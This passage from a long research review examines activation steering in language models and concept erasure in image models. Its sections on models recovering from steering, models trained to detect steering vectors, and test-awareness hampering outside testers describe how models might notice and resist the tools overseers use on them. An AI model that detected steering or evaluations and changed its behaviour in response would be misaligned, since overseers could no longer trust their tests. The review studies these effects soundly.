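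The same coefficient has a stronger effect with some features than with others, so McKenzie and colleagues calibrated each feature separately, looking for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points. Without steering, answers averaged about 91 points, and none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of about 4,900 steered answers and recovered in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B) restarted in at most 1.2 percent and recovered in under 1 percent. The effect does not depend on SAE features, since the 70B model also recovered in 3.6 percent of answers when steered with vectors made from Wikipedia articles.

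The researchers say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training, so the results don't establish that larger models resist steering more. They also steered the 70B model at an earlier layer, 41 percent of the way through its layers, compared with 48 to 62 percent for the others. They chose the earlier layer partly because the recoveries there were easier to interpret, and they suspect that it leaves more layers to correct the push. If so, some of the gap between the 70B model and the others comes from the choice of layer.

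These rates also exclude recoveries without an announced restart. The researchers tried a judge for gradual recoveries but did not use it, because a human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to the answers it scored 8 or higher.

### Why the push has to be of middling strength

A model can recover only when the steering is strong enough to pull the opening of the answer off topic but weak enough that the model can still write coherently. Weak steering leaves the answer on topic, so there is nothing to recover from, while very strong steering reduces the text to repetition and the model can't write a coherent second attempt.

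McKenzie and colleagues checked this by steering the 70B model at ten strengths. Restarts peaked at 2.7 percent and recoveries at 1.0 percent, both at strengths slightly below the calibrated level. The rates were lower than in the main experiment because every feature got the same strength, which was too much for some and too little for others. With about 226 answers at each strength, the peaks amount to roughly six restarts and two recoveries, so the exact strengths at which they occur are uncertain.

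An answer that is good from the first sentence has only one attempt and never counts as a recovery, so the scoring separates recovery from steering that was too weak to have an effect. This matters because most first attempts were either on topic or completely derailed. If a third of first attempts scored 90 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 30 even though the steering had failed in a third of cases. A recovery rate of 3.8 percent across all answers would then be 5.7 percent among the derailed ones.

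Steering also needs a moderate strength to succeed, as in Bas and Novak's experiments, but the usable range differs between concepts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classified 1.4 million answers from three small models as under-steered, successful or over-steered. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took answers from unaffected to incoherent, while other concepts had a wide usable range. A study that applies one strength to every concept may therefore be averaging over under-steered, successful and over-steered answers.

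### Disabling 26 features

To find features involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues paired the model's unsteered answers with the wrong questions and compared these with correctly matched pairs. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. They then set these features to zero during steering and, as a control, separately did the same to random features with similar activity.

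| | Nothing disabled | 26 selected features disabled | Random features disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first attempt | 26.3 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| Answers with a restart | 7.4% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Answers with a recovery | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The drop from 3.8 to 2.8 percent is a drop from about 185 recoveries to 137, which is unlikely to be chance. So the features contribute to recovery, but nearly three quarters of the recoveries still happened without them. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so they don't look like detectors for straying off topic. On 20 new questions, disabling all 26 features lowered recoveries from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, but that is only a drop from about 12 answers to nine.

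Disabling a part of a network can understate its importance if other parts seem to make up for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this apparent self-repair is often no response to damage. They studied four models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Of 81 directions in later parts of the models, 52 acted as counterweights, which support the verdict less as the neurons' signal grows. (They had picked directions linked to words for true and false, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.)

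Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 4. Removing the neuron's signal also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. A vector that amplified the signal would also increase the opposition. If this is common, the assumption of passivity is wrong in many cases where the text shows no restart. But Ahmad and colleagues established the proportional rule only for activations within the natural range, and strong steering often exceeds that range.

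### What sets off a restart

A model might restart because it detects the steering, or only because the text it has written so far is off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues copied the openings of derailed answers into the unsteered model and let it continue. It restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, and about 95 percent of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted in only 2 to 3 percent of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

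It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, because the steering is still active. On a separate relevance scale, steered text with no help scored 8.7, steered text given an on-topic opening as long as the corrected passage scored 30.4, and text that followed real corrections scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that on-topic context explains about half of the improvement. However, they count an episode as resistance only if the later attempt beat the first, and they did not select the other continuations for success. That difference would inflate the 54.5, so the share that context leaves unexplained may be smaller.

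Since the text triggers the restart, recovery should be rarer when steering doesn't obviously change the topic. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract features because models struggle to recognise steering with them as abnormal. A vector that suppresses the idea of being tested, like Anthropic's, may leave nothing in the text that looks like a mistake, so the 3.8 percent rate is a poor guide to how often models would recover from it.

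Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. An instruction unrelated to the steered concept can therefore change the result of a steering experiment.

### Models trained to detect steering

Models can also learn to detect the vector itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether a concept vector had been added to their activations and, if so, which concept. On 121 concepts not in the training set, the trained models detected between 43 and 95.5 percent of vectors, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Before training, none detected more than 8.1 percent.

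The detectors work well only for certain directions. In Gemma 2 9B, the trained model detected 89 percent of CAA vectors but at most 9 percent of vectors of the same length from methods whose directions had little in common with CAA's.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models that detect steering also resist it. They steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer on each of 150 factual questions. The table gives the share of answers that contained the intended error, averaged over six steering strengths.

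| Model | Vectors detected after training | Steering success before training | Steering success after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% | +25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% | +13.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% | +12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | +9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% | +4.3 |

Every trained model was easier to steer, partly because the untrained models gave incoherent answers. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the untrained Qwen2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. An incoherent answer doesn't name the intended wrong answer, so it counts as a failure of steering.

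Suppose 55 of an untrained model's 100 answers are gibberish and 20 of the other 45 contain the intended error. The success rate is 20 percent, although 44 percent of the coherent answers contain the error. A trained model with the same tendency and no gibberish would score 44 percent, and the 24-point increase would come entirely from fluency. To compare how easily a vector steers two models, a researcher needs the success rate among coherent answers as well as the overall rate.

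Fine-tuning itself also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest increase in steering success, fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent on school mathematics. Even without steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests after training, up from 1 percent. Steering at the highest strength raised compliance by 32 points in the trained model and 18 in the untrained one. The researchers suggest that training made the models less reliable at sticking to facts and refusing harmful requests, and that the signal the models use to report a vector does not help them counteract it. Training the same models for equally long on an unrelated task would help separate these two causes.

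Evidence that models detect steering without such training is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates in open models with no false positives. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B just made it more likely to say yes, even when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. The worry for safety tests is that a model will detect steering and change its behavior in response. The experiments with trained detectors show models reporting a vector, which is much less than changing their behavior because of it.

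### A forecast that steering will stop working

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that simple steering works only within a range of strengths. If the steering is too weak, the model recovers, and if it is too strong, the model loses its abilities. If this range narrows as models improve, eventually no strength will work. The post suggests this could happen as quickly as test-awareness developed, which went from the first signs in Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to a serious obstacle for outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. However, how fast one ability developed is weak evidence of how fast another will.

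The post also includes a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. Its author subtracted the activation at "hawk" from the one at "owl" and used the difference to try to make the models call a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The author measured the damage with five simple coding questions. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. On two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, the usable range of steering strengths again shrank with size across the three smallest models.

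This supports a narrowing range for false facts, but it doesn't show that recovery causes the narrowing. In the comments, the author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, and concedes that specific false facts may be unusually hard to steer towards. Explicit recovery is also far too rare to close the range from below, since even Llama 3.3 70B failed to recover in 96 percent of steered answers.

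Earlier evidence comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered refusal with CAA in three sizes of Llama 2 and fitted this curve to the largest effect at each size:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all the decline occurs between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable numbers for three models, so a close fit is weak evidence for the trend. Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra layers in larger models "drown out" the vector, but they did not test this.

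Other results suggest the opposite, that larger models are easier to steer. In the Pythia family, Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect grew about 3.4 times before levelling off. Khan and colleagues failed to reach their refusal threshold with 12 of 100 features in Gemma 2 2B but only 2 of 75 in Gemma 2 9B. They used layer 20 in both models, which is proportionally earlier in the larger one, so depth may account for some of the difference.

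The evidence is mixed for test-awareness, the use of steering that most concerns the post's author. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) steered models towards the idea of being tested and scored how strongly their answers showed it on a scale from 0 to 3. The largest increase was about 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B, which fits the forecast. But within each model the effect grew with every further stage of training, so more training does not necessarily make a model harder to steer.

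Several commenters objected that the post tested only the simplest kind of steering. One reported that a different method showed no clear limit as model size increased, in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author replied that better methods would be welcome, but that developers who depend on steering would have to keep finding new ones as models improve.

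## Erasing the horse from Stable Diffusion and damaging the donkey

Image models allow a more direct test of the independence assumption than language models do, because it is easier to tell which concepts are close to the target. A donkey plainly resembles a horse more than a teapot does, whereas it is often unclear which of a language model's behaviours are close enough to the target to be at risk from steering. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, using 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They also offered a proof that damage to related concepts is unavoidable, but their measurements are more convincing than the proof.

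### Three ways to suppress a horse

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced, uses the model's own knowledge of horses to train it away from them. At each training step, a frozen copy of the model predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the prompt "horse" and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the word contributes. The edited model then learns to reverse that contribution:

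new prediction for "horse" = prediction without a prompt − η × (prediction with "horse" − prediction without a prompt)

η sets the strength of the edit. If one number in the prediction is 2 without a prompt and 5 with "horse", the word adds 3, and with η = 1 the edited model learns to predict 2 − 3 = −1.

ESD's effect depends on which layers it retrains. Cross-attention layers respond directly to the words of the prompt, so retraining only those layers works best when the prompt names the target. Gandikota and colleagues recommend this for artists' styles, and retraining the other layers for nudity or objects. Wang and colleagues retrained the cross-attention layers even though their targets were objects, which may have made ESD less effective on prompts that imply a horse without naming it.

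Wang and colleagues describe STEREO as a two-stage method. It first searches for artificial word vectors that still make the model draw a horse. It then retrains the model to suppress the subspace these vectors span, meaning every weighted sum of them.

SEOT edits the prompt's vectors each time someone generates a picture, without changing the model's weights. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, developed it for prompts such as "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion often drew glasses anyway. The text encoder always produces 77 vectors, so a short prompt comes with dozens of padding vectors, which also carry the prompt's meaning. Setting either the vector for "glasses" or all the padding vectors to zero left the glasses in the picture. Setting both to zero removed them but often changed other parts of the picture.

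SEOT therefore combines the unwanted word's vector and the padding into one matrix, splits the matrix into components, and shrinks a component of strength σ to σe^(−σ). A component of strength 5 shrinks to 0.03, while one of strength 0.1 shrinks only to 0.09. This mostly removes the meaning that the word and the padding share. SEOT then adjusts the vectors so that the unwanted word influences the picture less and the other words keep their influence. But the method requires the unwanted word to be in the prompt, and "a jockey at the racetrack" contains no vector for "horse".

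### Strong erasure or intact neighbours

Wang and colleagues used four kinds of prompt for each target. Direct prompts named the target, while indirect prompts instead used words that often accompany it, such as "jockey" and "saddle". Neighbour prompts named related concepts, and control prompts named unrelated ones, such as a cactus. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, then assigned each picture one of 65 labels.

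Erasure is the share of pictures from direct prompts that CLIP did not label as the target. Neighbour preservation is CLIP's accuracy on each neighbour after the edit divided by its accuracy before, averaged over the neighbours. If CLIP recognised 80 percent of the original model's donkeys and 60 percent of the edited model's, the donkey's score would be 75 percent. The table gives averages over five targets (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle), except that SAeUron's average leaves out castle.

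| Method | How it suppresses the target | Erasure | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | Retrains against word vectors that bring the target back | 99.8% | 18.0% |
| CPE | Trains small gates in the network while anchoring other concepts | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| SLD | Pushes each denoising step away from the target | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| RECE | Recalculates weights, including for vectors that bring the target back | 99.4% | 56.1% |
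| AdvUnlearn | Retrains against adversarial prompts | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| TRUST | Retrains only neurons linked to the target | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| SalUn | Retrains the weights most sensitive to the target | 93.7% | 58.4% |
| SAFREE | Moves the prompt's vectors away from the target | 91.4% | 64.7% |
| SEOT | Weakens the target word and the padding | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| ESD | Trains the model to reverse what the word contributes | 80.7% | 80.6% |
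| UCE | Recalculates cross-attention weights from a formula | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| EDiff | Retrains with separate goals for erasing and keeping | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| SAeUron | Switches off SAE features | 78.4% | 59.0% |

No method combines more than 90 percent erasure with more than 80 percent preservation. STEREO erases the target almost completely (its results for the five separate targets average 98.5 percent erasure, not 99.8) but keeps only 18 percent of the neighbours. SEOT keeps 85.1 percent, but 24.5 percent of the pictures from indirect prompts still show the target, compared with 58.7 percent before any edit and 3.5 percent with STEREO. For dogs, this figure rose from 27 percent before the SEOT edit to 30 percent after.

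CPE erased about as much as STEREO on direct prompts and kept four times as much of the neighbours, so the trade-off can be less steep than in STEREO's result. SAeUron did poorly on both measures, largely because it almost destroyed the dog's neighbours, which shows that poor results on both can come from the method as well as from the concept. But the damage was concentrated on related concepts. Preservation of the unrelated controls stayed above 85 percent in every method except STEREO, so most of these edits did not simply make the model worse at drawing everything.

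### Neighbours that are horses

Wang and colleagues chose the neighbours from lists of related concepts by comparing activations, and many of them are examples of the target. The horse's neighbours were pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule, and the dog's were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that can draw a labrador can draw a dog, so a method that fully erased dogs would have to score close to zero on neighbour preservation, and STEREO scored 1.8 percent.

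Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, made the opposite choice in their benchmark, EraseBench. They treated "puppy" and "beagle" as synonyms for "dog", and counted it as a failure if the model could still generate them after "dog" was erased. The same picture of a beagle would therefore count in favour of a method in one study and against it in the other.

Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test than mares, which are themselves horses, and Wang and colleagues show that STEREO visibly degraded both when it erased horses. But their preservation scores average donkeys with mares and stallions, so it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable. The labels also affect the erasure score, because a picture of a horse counts as erased if CLIP labels it "mare". In a separate check, CLIP recognised the targets 97 percent of the time, but that check compared the five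 targets only with each other.

### The entanglement coefficient

To predict the damage, Wang and colleagues define a concept's region as the set of activations that lead to pictures of it, widened by a margin ρ. The entanglement coefficient is

κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts share / volume of the target's region

so κ is 0 when the target has a region to itself and 1 when other concepts cover all of it.

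They estimated κ from samples because nobody can compute such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions. They ran the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name, and recorded the activation in the middle of the network, halfway through the denoising. They set ρ to the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of the target's activations. κ is the share of the target's activations that lie within ρ of at least one neighbour's activation. If 40 of the 50 horse activations were that close to an activation for mare, donkey or another neighbour, κ would be 0.8.

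The estimates of κ were 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog. Having more neighbours does not by itself raise κ much. Castle has six, including fortress and palace, but each covers only 5 to 12 percent of castle's region. Mare alone covers 78 percent of horse's region, compared with 41 percent for donkey, so much of horse's κ measures overlap with other horses.

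κ also depends on where and when the activations come from. Castle's κ was 0.27 halfway through the denoising but 0.77 at step 10 of 50, almost level with the animals. Across six layers, it ranged from zero to 0.39. The order of the concepts was more stable than the values.

With STEREO, neighbour preservation fell in exactly the order κ predicts, from 32.0 percent for castle through 27.6, 14.7 and 13.8 to 1.8 percent for dog. κ predicts the size of the losses less well. Castle's κ is about a third of cat's, but erasing castle reduced its neighbours' accuracy by 68 percent, and erasing cat reduced its neighbours' accuracy by 72 percent.

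Wang and colleagues later added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with κ between 0.37 and 0.83, and tested them with four methods. Average preservation again fell in the predicted order, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and average preservation with the same four methods is −0.83. The correlation can't arise only because high-κ targets have neighbours that are examples of the target, since all the snake's neighbours are snakes and its κ is low.

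When the results are separated by target, only SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castle and ESD on snake passed both the 90 and the 80 percent marks. Castle and snake are the two targets with the lowest κ, so κ is a useful warning before an edit. As with the personality vectors that weakened refusal, overlap predicts which cases are risky better than it predicts the amount of damage.

### The bound and STEREO's displacements

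The theorem says that a thorough edit has to move other concepts by at least a certain amount:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target, and γ is an upper limit on the average distance the edit moves the activations of prompts about other concepts. Moving an activation by a distance d changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most L × d. Wang and colleagues estimated L at 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts in the unedited model. For the horse, with ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.81 × 0.95/0.174, or about 4.4 units of distance.

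Wang and colleagues then measured how far STEREO moved the neighbours of each target. They took these measurements from a later layer and used whole activations rather than averages over positions in the picture, so the estimate of 0.174 does not apply to them. Instead, they calculated the L that would make the bound exact for each target, and found nearly the same value every time.

An L calculated this way can't test whether the bound holds, because any displacement satisfies the bound for some value of L. It can test whether displacement grows in proportion to κ, but their κ came from the middle layer, whereas the theorem requires κ and displacement from the same layer. They also published κ for the later layer, which allows a fairer calculation:

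| Target | STEREO's displacement of neighbours | κ, middle layer | Implied L | κ, same layer as the displacement | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 75.9 | 0.27 | 0.0035 | 0.39 | 0.0050 |
| Cat | 234.2 | 0.77 | 0.0032 | 0.36 | 0.0015 |
| Horse | 233.4 | 0.81 | 0.0034 | 0.61 | 0.0025 |
| Bear | 240.9 | 0.82 | 0.0033 | 0.91 | 0.0036 |
| Dog | 257.0 | 0.89 | 0.0034 | 0.76 | 0.0029 |

With κ from the same layer, the implied L varies more than threefold and the proportionality disappears. Even the middle-layer result is little more than one comparison between castle and a group of animals with nearly equal κ.

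Displacement is also a poor measure of damage. ESD moved the dog's neighbours by 235.4 units and STEREO by 257.0, yet ESD preserved 93.5 percent of their accuracy and STEREO preserved 1.8 percent. The smoothness assumption limits how much a small movement can change the picture, but it doesn't imply that a large movement must change it much. Even a sound lower bound on γ would therefore not prove that the neighbours look worse.

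### Gaps in the proof

In the proof, every horse prompt has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of all other prompts lies in the overlap and has to move as far, so the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

But κ is a share of the horse's region, while the average is taken over prompts about everything else. The proof should use the share of those other prompts that fall inside the horse's region, which can be far smaller. Suppose the horse's region has a volume of 10, of which 8 overlaps with the regions of other concepts, and those other regions together have a volume of 1,000. Then κ is 0.8, or 80 percent, but if the other prompts are spread evenly over their regions, only 0.8 percent of them land in the overlap, and the bound on the average would be 100 times lower.

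An appendix adds an assumption called mass-volume regularity to close this gap. In words, the assumption is that the other prompts fall in the overlap in proportion to the overlap's share of the volume they occupy. The accompanying inequality puts that share at κ or more. In the example, the proportional share is 0.008 and κ is 0.8, so the wording doesn't support the inequality. Using the inequality on its own assumes the missing step.

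The measurements for horse suggest the gap is large enough to matter. In the middle layer, STEREO moved the neighbours by about 9.0 units and the controls by 2.1. If the other 64 labels represented all other concepts, and seven neighbours moved by 9.0 and the rest by 2.1, the average movement would be 2.9. The bound requires at least about 4.3 if ε is STEREO's 7.5 percent rate of horses from indirect prompts. This doesn't strictly refute the bound, since other animals may have moved more than the controls, and the true L may be larger than 0.174. A better bound would replace κ with the share of neighbour activations that lie in the horse's region, which could be calculated from the recorded activations.

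The proof also assumes a minimum displacement Δ for every prompt in the target's region. This assumption is redundant for prompts that always produce a horse, because smoothness already implies that they move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The proof then applies the same minimum to neighbours within the margin ρ "by continuity", but continuity does not justify this, because a displacement of 5 units at one point can fall to zero a short distance away.

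Smoothness implies only the weaker result that a neighbour at distance d from such a horse prompt must move by at least (1 − ε)/L − d. By the same assumption, a donkey prompt that never produces a horse must lie at least 1/L, or about 5.7 units, from any prompt that always does. The minimum move is then zero or less, so the donkey prompt need not move at all. Smoothness requires a prompt to move only if it produces horses at a rate above ε, which is true of "mare" but not necessarily of "donkey".

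The proof therefore assumes that the donkey must change when the horse does. This may often be true in practice, because the two words pass through many of the same weights. But that would be a fact about current methods, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

### Other concepts and newer models

These experiments cover ten kinds of object, and four of the first five targets are animals with similar κ values. Wang and colleagues did not test artistic styles, real people or harmful content, which developers usually want to erase.

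They repeated the test on SDXL, a larger model with similar cross-attention layers, but used only ESD and three targets. Preservation was 90.9 percent for cat (κ = 0.65), 85.0 for castle (0.72) and 77.1 for dog (0.92). Preservation fell as κ rose, as predicted, but three targets would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Castle's κ was 0.27 in the older model, so a developer would have to measure κ again for every new model.

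FLUX, a newer model, processes text and image together in joint attention layers and has no layer comparable to the one used for κ. A substitute measure gave values near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots, so it could not distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. After ESD, the neighbours still lost most of their accuracy, keeping only 36 to 41 percent of it, while the controls kept at least 95 percent. Castle did hardly better than dog.

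The same estimate of κ showed no overlap in FLUX's text encoder for any of the five original targets. If that estimate is right, the concepts became entangled in the network that turns noise into a picture, and a text encoder that separates concepts better would not prevent the damage.

### Which relations carry the damage

EraseBench includes artistic styles and sorts concepts by how they relate to the erased one. Amara and colleagues tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to check whether the model could still generate related concepts. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on related concepts for three of the methods.

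| Relation to the erased concept | Example | Before erasure | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | Cat and tiger | 85.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Similar artistic style | Van Gogh and Cézanne | 69.0% | 22.8% | 49.2% | 27.4% |
| Same narrow category | Goldfish and guppy | 92.1% | 36.7% | 66.9% | 60.1% |
| Often named as a pair | Sun and moon | 88.5% | 57.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% |

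Averaged over these methods, accuracy fell by 36 points for artists and 38 for members of the same category, but only 20 for objects that look similar and 24 for pairs. The losses for artists are a problem for anyone who wants to protect one painter's style without affecting others. Some of the pairs, such as needle and thread or lock and key, look nothing alike, so concepts may become entangled because people mention or photograph them together. The same kind of association lets "jockey" produce a horse.

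In EraseBench, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, UCE damaged related concepts least but erased weakly. In the group of similar-looking objects, the erased object still appeared in 42 percent of pictures. Unrelated concepts, such as a hot air balloon when "cat" was erased, hardly changed with any method.

CLIP's accuracy doesn't reflect all of the damage, because CLIP can still classify a picture as a tiger when the tiger's legs are misplaced. A separate model scored the pictures for visible flaws, with higher scores being better. Its score for concepts related to "cat" fell from 87.7 before erasure to between 72 and 75 after. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also mostly preferred those from the unedited model.

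Amara and colleagues tried to protect neighbouring concepts by listing them for the method to keep. When they erased cats and listed tigers and panthers, the neighbours improved, though some distortions remained, and the model gradually started generating cats again as the list grew. They show this in example pictures rather than measuring it, but it is the same trade-off that Wang and colleagues found, here within a single method.

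### An edit that tries to avoid other concepts

In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the trade-off by limiting which directions an edit can use. A cross-attention layer multiplies each prompt vector by a weight matrix, which the edit changes. HOSE collects the vectors of concepts worth keeping, finds the directions in which they have almost no component, and restricts the edit to those directions.

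Suppose prompt vectors have two numbers and every protected concept lies along (1, 0). To erase a concept at (3, 4), HOSE makes an edit that responds only to the second number. A protected concept at (2, 0) is unchanged, but an unprotected neighbour at (3, 3) changes almost as much as the target.

In a real model, few directions are completely free of other concepts, so HOSE needs a threshold for how much of those concepts a direction may contain. It uses a strict threshold in the early layers, which mostly affect texture and structure, and a looser one in the deeper layers. Wei and colleagues also tried a single threshold for all layers while erasing nudity. They counted exposed body parts and measured general image quality with FID (lower is better).

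| Setting | Exposed body parts detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 560 | 32.6 |
| Strict threshold everywhere | 178 | 31.3 |
| HOSE | 116 | 34.9 |
| Loose threshold everywhere | 54 | 40.3 |

HOSE thus balances erasure against general image quality better than some older methods. RECE, for example, left 98 exposed body parts but had an FID of 40.4. Loosening the threshold still increased erasure and made the pictures worse.

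Wei and colleagues also report failures with objects. Erasing "parachute" lowered its detection by 97 percentage points, but erasing "cassette player" lowered its detection by only 56. They attribute the smaller drop to overlap with other electronic devices, and found blurred and distorted textures in the pictures. Erasing "tench", a freshwater fish, lowered its detection by 64 points and that of churches and cassette players by 11 points each. They suggest that the edit also suppressed features these pictures share, such as repetitive textures. However, most of the published figures differ by multiples of about 2.8 points, which suggests that each test used 36 pictures, so a drop of 11 points would be only four pictures.

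The five objects in this test were a spaniel, a cassette player, a church, a parachute and a tench. None is a close neighbour of another, so the results are little help in predicting whether erasing a tench with HOSE would damage a carp. *SuMa* (2025) deals with close neighbours more directly, by moving the target onto a similar concept, such as a garbage truck onto a semi-trailer truck. It reports removing narrow concepts completely while keeping the model useful. But it too evaluates what remains by FID and by how well pictures match their prompts overall. Wang and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison.

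## Erased concepts that come back

An edit meant to erase horses from an image model can damage its images of donkeys and still fail to remove horses. In Wang and colleagues' tests, prompts about jockeys and saddles produced some horses even after STEREO, the most thorough edit. Such results break the assumption of completeness, that an edit prevents the model from producing the concept in response to any prompt.

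There are three possible reasons an erased concept comes back. The edit may block the concept's name, or one way of wording it, but not the concept itself. It may close only some of the concept's routes to the output. Or it may stop the model from using the knowledge without removing it. More than one of these can be true of the same edit, but they call for different remedies.

### Red cars and starry nights

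In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how a prompt's wording affects erasure. Their benchmark, SEE, covers 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and up to three attributes (size, colour and material), each with three options. This gives 1 + 9 + 27 + 27 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures per prompt. The table gives the results from CLIP for version 1.4. Three models that answer questions about pictures gave similar results.

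| Method | Erased object still appears, across all its prompts | Other objects appear correctly | Erased object's attribute appears on another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

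The edits worked best on the bare name and close variants. A model could still draw a red car after "car" was erased, and a red bird after "bird" was erased with any of the six methods. The edits therefore don't simply block a word, probably because the text encoder gives the word a different vector in each phrase. Suppose "car" has the vector (1, 0) by itself and (0.6, 0.8) in "red car". An edit that cancels the model's response to the first number removes the car from the prompt "car" but leaves most of the signal in "red car".

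Erasing a whole category did even less. After the researchers erased "vehicle", 92 to 95 percent of the pictures from prompts such as "car" and "red car" still showed a vehicle, compared with 96 percent before. In seven of the 11 groups, the figure stayed above 80 percent with every method. An edit this narrow might suit some developers, but it would barely help one who wanted a model that draws no vehicles.

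The last column of the table shows a side effect that Saha and colleagues call attribute leakage. They asked for two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". The edited model left out the bench but drew a wooden bird. This kind of transfer occurred in 35 percent of the original model's pictures, and the edits raised that rate by 17 to 26 percentage points. The edit had erased the noun but not its adjective, and in the researchers' attention maps the influence of "wooden" shifted from the bench to the bird.

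When the object still appeared after an edit, attention from its name tended to be scattered across the picture instead of focused on the object. The object may therefore have been produced by something other than the usual link between its name and that part of the picture. One candidate is the prompt's padding vectors, which SEOT has to suppress because they also carry meaning. Saha and colleagues did not test this.

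An erased concept can also come back when the prompt leaves out its name. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) erased "Van Gogh style" with SPM, then prompted the model with "A painting of starry night". The picture still had Van Gogh's style, which they attribute to the two phrases occurring together. *The Starry Night* is one of his most famous paintings, so this prompt comes close to naming him.

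Their evaluation covers 11 methods and 18 concepts. The researchers had GPT-4o write prompts related to each concept without mentioning it, then kept those that made the original model produce the concept. For objects, nearly all the methods left unrelated concepts mostly intact, but many failed to block the erased object on these related prompts. Because the prompts were selected this way, the test can show that indirect prompts still produce an erased concept, but not how often an ordinary user would see this happen.

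### Celebrities who return after more training

Further training can also bring a concept back under the same prompt that the edit had blocked. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) called this "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. They used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds) or the character Iron Man from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen images of other celebrities, objects or characters, as a developer might in a routine update. The table gives the share of images that showed the erased concept before and after this fine-tuning.

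| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% to 95% | 19% to 99% | 0% to 10% |
| EraseDiff | 0% to 69% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 37% |
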